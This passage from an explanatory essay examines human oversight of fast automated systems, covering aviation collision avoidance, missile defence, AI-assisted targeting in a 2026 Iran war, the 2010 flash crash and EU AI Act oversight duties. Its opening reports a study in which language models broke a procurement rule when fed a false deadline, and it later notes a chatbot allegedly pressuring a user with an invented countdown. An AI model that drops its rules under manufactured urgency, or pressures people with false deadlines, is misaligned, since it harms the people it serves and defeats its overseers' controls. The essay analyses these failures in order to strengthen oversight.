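Companies can download and adapt ten of the twelve models, and none of the twelve was a Claude model, so the study doesn't test whether Anthropic's instruction to be sceptical of urgency works. It does show why a developer would want such an instruction. Invoking a deadline was often more effective than claiming authority. In the same setting, GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier 67% of the time when an employee openly overruled the regulation, compared with 9% under the deadline. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat a blunt override as a challenge to the rules but accept a deadline as a fact about the situation.

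The retailer's security assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose its instructions forbid it from disconnecting the payment system without approval, and someone using a staff account claims that the intruder will finish in two minutes. The assistant might decide that the rule doesn't apply in an emergency, although the retailer wrote it for emergencies. The person using the account might even be the intruder, trying to shut the shop down.

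An AI that reviews other agents' actions could be vulnerable too, though Okamoto and colleagues tested only models that made recommendations. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode sees the user's request, though never the agent's explanations, and an anxious user might demand immediate action whatever the consequences. A company could test its reviewer by submitting the same harmful action with a calm request and with an urgent one, and comparing how often the reviewer blocks it in each case.

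Asking the models to check their recommendations helped many of them. When an employee asked neutrally, models that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, and those that had followed it kept their answer at least 80% of the time. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, which tended to abandon its compliant answers and keep its noncompliant ones. For most of these models, software could automatically request this check before any rushed purchase went through, which would take seconds.

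Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers. In 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its explanation, so an attentive reviewer would usually have a clue to the problem. But the reviewer would receive the deadline along with the request, and hurried people tend to give an AI's recommendation more weight. The company has to give the reviewer enough time to read the explanation, and the purchasing software should automatically reject uncertified suppliers unless someone with the authority to do so has granted an exception.

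## What can people control when events move faster than they can review?

The retailer's manager has minutes to check an alert, but the pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have about half a minute. International rules require those pilots to follow the machine's instructions at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

### A collision near Lake Constance

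Large airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time until each one's closest approach. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of a 2002 accident, describes how it works. Above 20,000 feet, the system first warns the pilots 48 seconds before closest approach. They should then look for the other aircraft but not yet change course. At 35 seconds, it instructs them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Both crews should respond within seconds and tell the controller afterwards.

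On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the phones, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
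| 21:34:42 | Both crews get the first warning |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing reports its descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
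| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was approaching from the left. The two planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. It also cites contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller first, while the Boeing operator's manual ranked TCAS first, and each crew had followed its own training.

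The crews might have avoided the collision if they had agreed on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the two would probably have missed each other. TCAS gives the two aircraft coordinated instructions, so a pilot who overrides one can cause a collision that also kills the crew that obeyed.

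In a near-collision in Japan in January 2001, one crew had also obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures so that pilots follow TCAS instructions and never manoeuvre against them. The new wording took effect in November 2003. Engineers also revised the TCAS software so that it could reverse its instructions in more cases where one aircraft was following the other up or down.

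### When obeying at once makes sense

The investigators argued that TCAS should come first because it issues an instruction only when the ordinary means of keeping aircraft apart have already failed. Asking the controller to confirm would mean relying on the safeguard that had just failed, and could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

Pilots have several other reasons to obey TCAS. Its task is narrow, and it only has to keep two aircraft apart, not judge anyone's intentions. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan evaluated it in service, and a 1993 revision reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude. Pilots can learn little in a few seconds of searching a dark sky for another aircraft's lights. Obeying a false alarm usually means an unnecessary altitude change of a few hundred feet. By the pause rule, a check that catches few errors and may lead to a collision isn't worth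 making.

People still control such a system, but in advance, when they test the software, write the rule and train the crews. The retailer's manager has less reason to obey her security assistant. Three of its last ten alarms were false, she has time to read the logs, and nobody else's safety depends on her following its advice at the same moment.

### Warnings from a satellite and a missile battery

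Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts how the system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted a system that was new and unfinished. He later put the odds that he was right at about even. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

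Petrov's job was to report, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. If the attack had been real, ground radar should have detected the missiles some minutes later, so his superiors would have lost part of their warning time. If he had confirmed a false attack, they might have launched missiles that nobody could recall. His decision supports keeping a human check in such a system, but it is weak evidence for trusting intuition, because another officer with the same doubts might have passed the warning on.

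On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery, a system designed to shoot down missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. A Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had held fire, because its flight path was about to change.

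On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer who ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, without meaning to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so the order had the effect of approving a launch, and the battery fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones,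 so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

| Warning | Time to act | Loss from obeying a false warning | Loss from ignoring a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision | About 35 seconds | Usually a few hundred feet of altitude | Two aircraft |
| Soviet satellites | Minutes | Possibly a nuclear war | Part of the warning time |
| Patriot | About a minute | An allied aircraft and its crew | The battery, or whatever it protects |

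A short deadline therefore doesn't justify obedience by itself. Pilots using TCAS and crews operating Patriot both have little time to decide, but a pilot who obeys a false alarm rarely hurts anyone, while a Patriot crew that fires on one can kill people.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the 2026 Iran war, AI helped speed up a long series of separate decisions. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence to identify and rank targets. The system included Anthropic's Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds.

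A pace of a thousand targets a day can't alone show how carefully people reviewed each one. It works out to one target every 86 seconds, but twenty people checking in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each, and the military assembles much of its target list long before a war.

The best-documented failure is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ.

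The Pentagon says people make the decisions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A 2023 directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate.

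In March, sources including former military officials blamed people for the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) reports that analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed or failed to record public information about the school. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information and no older images for comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the target.

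Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry give the software a larger role. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that had once taken hours. Some relied on the system to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

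These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People made the original mistake, and some of their colleagues then expected the software to catch it, which Skitka would call an error of omission. The September account deserves more weight on how staff used Maven because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, but the Pentagon hasn't published them.

More time to review the target on the day of the strike might not have saved the school in Minab. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading that database would have found the same wrong label. To catch the error, she would have needed the analyst's note, a comparison of old and new images, or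 an internet search.

Critics claim more broadly that human review of the targets had become nominal, with people approving strikes without enough time or information to refuse them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" and doubts that people had meaningful control. Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough.

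The reported findings support much of this criticism for Minab. It remains unproven for the other thousand targets that day, because these accounts don't give the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the share of targets they rejected. Hegseth's statement doesn't refute the criticism either, because a commander can make every decision personally and still have examined very little.

The hurry also had a different source from a pilot's. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that officials told Bloomberg the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and surprise has military value, but a walled compound does not move. The planners could have allowed another day for at least some fixed targets.

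### Five seconds without trading

Stock exchanges also handle events too fast for anyone to review, and one of them halted a crash automatically. On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling, dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reported on this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The following figures come from the report's summary, as reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

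At 2:32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

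At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest over the next six minutes while the price climbed. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, since the fund kept selling afterwards.

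*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the exchange's owner, describes the mechanism. The software paused the market when a chain of automatic sell orders would have moved the price more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel most kinds of orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Trading reopened at 1056.75, and the price reached 1097 within three minutes.

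A five-second pause is too short for a person to assess a market, but trading programs could adjust in that time. The pause was about ten times as long as the last sharp drop, which had taken half a second. People exercised control by choosing the six-point trigger and the length of the pause in advance.

A single recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, because such pauses follow steep falls, when prices may be about to rebound anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators judged that the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news. A badly chosen threshold can also make a halt useless. The separate halt for the whole stock market never triggered, because at that time of day it required a 20% fall and the Dow Jones index had dropped just under 10%.

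Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and when these took effect together, buyers disappeared. Some shares sold for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares while other exchanges carried on. Duffy believes orders then moved to places with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. He had an interest in praising his own exchange's method, and the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records disagreement about whether the slowdowns hurt or helped.

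The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a share on every US market for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. As with TCAS, the participants needed to act on the same instruction.

### Choosing limits before the rush

The Chicago exchange also used controls that took effect before a crash. It rejected orders priced further from the market than a preset limit, and it restricted how quickly firms could send messages. Neither control requires anyone to judge a trade as it happens. A military could control AI-supported targeting in similar ways, though a missile strike, unlike a trade, can't be cancelled afterwards.

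A limit set in advance works only as well as the information it relies on. US forces already had a rule that would have protected the school: military experts told Albergotti that they would have taken a target off the list if it had been identified as a school. The rule failed because the database recorded the site as a military compound. A better limit would also cover cases where nobody has checked how a site is used. For example, it could stop the software from proposing any fixed site until someone had compared recent images with older ones and searched public sources for civilian use.

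Commanders could cap the number of targets approved each day based on how many reviewers they have. If ten are on duty at all times and each target needs half an hour, they can review 480 targets a day. To approve 1,000, commanders would have to put about 21 reviewers on duty or cut each review to around 14 minutes. With a cap, they have to make that choice openly instead of letting reviews get shorter as the list grows.

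Slowing down can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that isn't struck today may fire tonight. Under the cap, moving targets could therefore take priority over buildings. Meanwhile, commanders can take a holding action, such as keeping a drone over a building to see who goes in and out.

An automatic halt could deal with errors that are likely to recur. If a check after a strike finds that a site labelled military was civilian, the software could suspend every other target with an equally old label until someone has rechecked it. This requires people to check results while the campaign is still running. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides. If the first thousand strikes happen within a day, people have little time to learn from the first hundred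 before the rest are carried out.

Software can do some of the checking too. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The number it missed would be better evidence of whether commanders can rely on it.

Acting in stages gives people more chances to discover a mistake. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* relays a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error was discovered only after forces had moved to compel an inspection of the ship. Unlike a missile strike, an inspection can reveal that a suspicion is wrong, but even this limited step was dangerous, and one source said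 that the incident could have started a war.

Speed isn't always a problem. The Washington Institute cites the general in charge of Air Force special operations as saying that, in the same war, AI cut the time needed to send threat warnings to US aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away from a threat that isn't there will usually do far less harm than a strike on the wrong building. Commanders could let such warnings through at full speed and still limit the pace of strikes.

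### What the US and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

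Being "involved" could mean studying the evidence for an hour or tapping "approve" every 86 seconds. It could also mean setting limits beforehand and letting a machine act within them, as the Chicago exchange did. The two governments don't specify in their public statements which of these they would accept, so neither can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

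## What does the law require, and who has the authority to stop?

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American and Chinese statements by listing what a human overseer must be able to do. The list applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students or decides who receives public benefits. The Act exempts purely military systems. A tool that guards an online shop's own network probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer could give its manager ninety seconds to respond and no stop button without breaking the Act's oversight rules.

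Even then, the retailer would have time to prepare. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under EU safety law.

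The Omnibus also softened a training rule that applies to the security assistant. Companies that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly concerns design, so it binds the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

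In the hiring example, a recruiter could ignore the ranking or restore an applicant whom the system had rejected. The power to reverse a rejection is of little use once somebody else has the job.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weaker protection, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

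Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can block a match, so if each caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if the same blurred photograph misled both. To keep the judgments independent, neither reviewer should know the other's answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection watchdog, the EDPS, recommends this arrangement for fast, safety-critical work.

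The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Police may have a good reason to hurry if a suspect is about to board a train, but a false match could lead them to arrest an innocent person.

### Who may stop the system?

The recruiter's employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The employer doesn't meet this duty if it assigns oversight to a trainee who isn't allowed to stop the system, even if the software has a good stop button.

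A deployer must also suspend the system itself if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. A recruiter who notices that the software rejects everyone over fifty therefore needs a quick way to reach someone who can suspend it for the whole company.

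Neither article explicitly authorizes the overseer to stop a system without asking a superior, or forbids her employer to punish her if she stops a system that turns out to have been right. Employment law may protect her, but she can't look that up first if she has two minutes to decide.

### How many minutes, and how many errors?

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without setting a minimum review time or detection rate. A recruiter reviewing 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and it is unclear from the text whether that is enough.

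Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Baum and Laux point out that its wording seems to call for a human in the loop, but that a person who approves everything can fill that role without providing any real oversight. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

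In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI regulator suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice (AESIA, 2025). In its example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake and enter the right one. The guide sets no pass mark for this test. For high-risk systems, the regulator generally prefers approval before each action to reversal afterwards, because the harm may be hard to undo. It also calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a record of the proposed and final actions.

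AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a mistake planted in a live system could cause a real one. That restriction makes sense for insulin dosing. But people catch far more errors when they expect them, so a doctor may do better in the test than on a busy ward. The EDPS report describes how airport security avoids this problem. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments during normal work, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them.

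AESIA's guide also refers to a future European standard, prEN 18229-1, that was meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, includes clauses on reaction time, overloaded reviewers, tests for automation bias, and cases where no human could intervene in time. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

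The standard is unlikely to set one review time for everybody. It isn't specific to any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, and no single review time could suit both insulin doses and job applications. It is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, whereas the recruiter's workload depends on her employer.

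A universal detection rate for AI errors would make little sense, because the rate that makes a check worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. Regulators could instead require each organisation to state the rate it needs, show by testing that its reviewers reach it, and report how often they reject correct advice in those tests. The tests would have to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

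*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can't verify a person's ability to override an AI any better than a client can. This is convincing if the regulator only reads the company's procedures, but too pessimistic if the regulator can order a test with planted errors.

### Which laws reach false urgency?

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

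Suppose the security assistant shows a false two-minute countdown and the manager disconnects the payment system unnecessarily. The countdown is deceptive and may well have changed her decision. But Article 5 refers to harm to a person or group of persons, and a company's lost sales may not count. If the assistant exaggerated the deadline because of a fault in its training, a court might also doubt that it used a deceptive technique under the ban. The complaint against Google alleges that a chatbot pressed a delusional user with an invented countdown. Similar conduct in Europe would be a much stronger case because the harm would be so grave.

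Consumer law is narrower but easier to apply. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that a product or a particular offer will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive the buyer of time to choose. If a retailer plans to keep a price all week but its shopping chatbot tells customers it will end in ten minutes, the retailer breaks this rule, and nobody has to prove that a customer suffered harm. The directive also bans materially inaccurate claims about the danger to buyers or their families if they don't buy the product.

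These bans protect consumers dealing with traders, so they don't cover an alert from a company's own software to its staff. They also don't stop a seller from advertising a real deadline in flashing red letters. Other kinds of pressure, such as "people who hesitate always regret it", fall under the directive's general rules on misleading and aggressive practices, which require a regulator to show that the practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision.

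These laws would rarely cover a false deadline at work, so the retailer has to deal with the problem when it buys the assistant. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, recommends contracts that cover logs, alerts, override functions and known failures. The retailer could add a term requiring every alert that contains a deadline to give the deadline's source.

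### Can human oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people can't do the checking these policies expect. As a result, he says, the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

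Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 applications a year and its staff get 300 of them wrong. A new algorithm would get 500 wrong, and human reviewers would catch 100 of those, leaving 400. If the office was going to use the algorithm anyway, the reviewers spare 100 people a wrong decision. But if it could get approval only by promising human review, the promise has led to 100 more wrong decisions a year than the staff made on their own. Green's objection is therefore strongest where a bad system would not have been accepted without the promise of oversight.

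The AI Act partly addresses his point, because it also sets requirements for accuracy and risk management and treats oversight as protection against the risks that remain. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, goes further and advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Developers don't always take that approach. The EDPS report describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the tools to do so.

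Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this description only partly. US investigators found that the safety driver was distracted, and the EDPS report says she was watching a television show on her phone. The investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She could have watched the road, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat, but Uber had designed a job in which one person's lapse of attention could be fatal.

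From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser could easily have been blamed for a wrong classification that her manager didn't allow her to correct.

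Neither argument means that companies should remove the human. The manager may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the company moved its nightly backup to a new address last week. When software rejects a job applicant, the applicant also needs someone who can review the decision and change it. Green would accept oversight that evidence supports, and Elish's problem shrinks if the overseer gets more control or less of the blame. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for keeping human control but continuously assessing whether it works, because ineffective oversight could make the results worse for the people affected. If repeated tests show that reviewers catch almost nothing, and better working conditions don't help, the organisation should stop counting the reviewers as a safeguard and restrict what the AI may do.

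### What the organisation has to supply

The retailer can work back from the deadline to see whether an alert leaves its manager enough time. Suppose she takes four minutes to reach her laptop, ten to read the logs and two to disconnect the system. If the copying will finish at 2:20, an alert at 2:00 leaves her four minutes to spare, but an alert at 2:10 comes six minutes too late for a proper check. For late alerts, the retailer has to authorise a holding action in advance or accept that she will decide without checking. For people who review cases all day, the EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions.

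She also needs authority to stop without asking anyone first. If she has to phone a director who takes fifteen minutes to answer, the intruder can copy another 37,500 cards at the rate in the earlier alert. The checklist calls for operators to have authority to halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a wider fault, and for a job description that explicitly mentions overriding. The manager needs separate written authority to halt the assistant and to disconnect the payment system, because authority to do one doesn't cover the other. Restarting the assistant can usually wait for a second person's approval.

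Protection from punishment matters because most of her pauses will look like mistakes afterwards. With 30% false alarms, seven pauses in ten delay a response to a real attack, even when pausing is better on average. A director who judged her by results would usually criticise her for following the better policy, and she would soon learn to disconnect at once. The EDPS report similarly says that people avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

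The retailer should therefore judge a pause by what she knew at the time. It could protect any pause of up to ten minutes in which she blocked the suspect account and opened the logs. That protection wouldn't apply if she silenced the alarm and went back to sleep.

Finally, the company needs records. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but those logs may not show why a person disagreed. A useful record would include the recommendation, when the manager opened it, what she checked, what she did and whether the alarm proved real.

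DLA Piper notes that a low number of overrides can mean either that a system works well or that people rely on it too much. The same ambiguity arose in Spain, where an external audit found that police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases. The retailer should therefore review a sample of approvals as closely as it reviews overrides. Otherwise, managers could avoid questions by simply agreeing with the assistant.
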